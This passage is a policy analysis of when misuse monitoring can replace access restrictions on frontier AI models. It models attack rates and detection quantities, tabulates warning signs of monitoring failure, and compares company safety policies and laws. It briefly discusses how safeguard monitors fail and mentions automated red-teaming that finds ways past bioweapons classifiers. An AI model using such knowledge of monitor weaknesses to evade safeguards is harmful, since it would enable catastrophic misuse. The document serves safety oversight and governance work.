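If q = 99% and u = 0, a general release lets 240 attempts through, which gives a 2.4% chance of a disaster each year and about 21% over ten years. With the original restriction of 0.95 and the same monitor, 12 attempts get through and the annual risk is 0.12%. Under the same best estimates, a general release was acceptable for ordinary break-ins, but it makes the annual risk of a disaster 20 times higher.

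If the decision-maker accepts a risk of 0.1% a year, monitoring without restrictions has to stop about 99.96% of attempts. To be 95% confident of that rate, an evaluator would need to see the monitor catch around 7,200 varied attacks without a miss. If u is 2%, the annual risk is 4.7% even with a perfect monitor.

The result also depends on the assumed chance of one in 10,000. If the true chance is one in a million, the annual risk of a general release is only 0.024%, well within the limit. Before a release, evaluating whether the model can cause such a disaster at all may therefore be more useful than slightly improving the monitor. If the model can, and the developer can't block the tasks involved, the restriction should stay until the harm becomes much less likely or possible to repair. Adding responders would not change that, but near misses can still be a reason to tighten access.

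### Signs that monitoring is failing

Some signs of failure appear before the number of successful attacks exceeds K. The table lists a suggested first response to each sign and a suggested condition for restoring the previous level of access.

| Sign | First response | Restore the restriction if |
|---|---|---|
| The backlog of unreviewed alarms grows | Add reviewers or block flagged requests automatically | Alarms still wait longer than an attack takes |
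| Outsiders report incidents first | Find out why monitoring missed them | Reports reach the agreed number |
| Detection takes longer | Let software stop suspicious tasks before a person reviews them | The lower q no longer meets the condition |
| Detection figures come only from tests | Audit real use and send unannounced test attacks | No audit is ready by an agreed date |

A small shortage of reviewers can quickly create a large backlog. If a monitor raises 10,000 alarms a day and reviewers can check 9,500, after a month 15,000 alarms are waiting and a new one waits more than a day and a half for review. The developer could clear the backlog by making the monitor less sensitive, but this would lower q and make the problem harder to see. Any change in sensitivity during a backlog should therefore require a new estimate of q.

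Outside reports need careful interpretation because their number also depends on how easy it is to report an incident. If the developer opens a public hotline, reports may rise even though monitoring has not become worse. A fall in reports is a good sign only if victims still know where to send them.

A detection rate doesn't show delays, which can be as long as the one in the Medicare breach. The developer should therefore report how long it takes to stop an attempt, both on average and for the slowest tenth of cases, because a few very slow cases can cause most of the harm.

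Test figures are the hardest sign to act on because nothing has visibly gone wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of building an automated system that finds ways past its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison with the bounties the company ran between April and September. Such a system can test a monitor far more often than people can, but its results don't show what real attackers do, since it was compared with people looking for rewards. Until there is an audit of real use, the decision-maker should use the pessimistic value of q.

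### What published policies ask for

Most published safety policies start with the model's capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine also include conditions for halting a release if a dangerous capability appears before adequate safeguards are in place. A fall in monitoring's catch rate after release is a different kind of trigger, which a developer would have to add separately.

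Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to addressing whether monitoring can replace a restriction. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument would probably require limits on the model's behaviour "and/or" quick detection of violations, along with evidence that attackers can't reliably get around these measures. A developer may therefore rely on detection, but the recommendation doesn't define "quick" or specify what share of violations must be detected. It also covers the theft of model weights, which is part of u.

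Anthropic cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because it fears that careful developers would fall behind and the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic paused general releases in November 2026 even though it no longer had that commitment. A voluntary pause can protect people as well as a promised one, but outsiders can't count on it when they approve a release.

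OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out releasing a model with "High" capabilities until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Without a numerical threshold for "sufficiently", two people could accept the same evidence and disagree about the release. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building.

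The table compares these policies with the main legal rules and two proposals.

| Policy or proposal | What it asks for | Closest of the four quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | A strong argument that safeguards work | q, and part of u |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Sufficiently low risk before release | q, indirectly |
| EU Code of Practice, on risk tiers | Measurable tiers based on capabilities; risk estimates optional | None directly |
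| California's SB 53, on thresholds | A published method for defining and assessing dangerous capabilities | None directly |
| Anthropic's proposed rules | The risk that remains after safeguards | V, q and u combined |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Safeguards that match a government hazard level | None directly |

None of these provisions requires a separate figure for V, q, u or K. Applying Anthropic's proposed rules would require some estimate of the first three, because nobody can judge the remaining risk without an idea of how many people will attempt harm and how many will succeed. The rules would also require a new public report if a developer releases a model to everyone with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one, which would cover many proposals to lift a restriction. In extreme cases, an agency could limit access to a model already in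 use, so the developer would not be the only one able to restore a restriction.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes instead that US government agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. Fixed levels are easier to enforce than a separate calculation for each release, and they keep developers from choosing their own standard. But a safeguard that is adequate for 2,000 attempts a month may be inadequate for 20,000, so the levels would need to account for the size of a release.

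California could ask for the missing numbers without a new kind of law. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state has to choose how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports as it carries out SB 53. The law binds large developers to their published frameworks, so a developer whose framework included a trigger, such as 16 outside reports a month, would have to act on it.

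The estimates could also form part of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because new abilities make AI models harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants. Westover doubts that a safety case for a dangerous model can be convincing yet, and expects that setting a standard for one will be hard. Estimates of V and u will often be little better than guesses, but if a developer publishes them, a critic who thinks that V is 4,000 instead of 2,000 can calculate how much of the restriction should stay.
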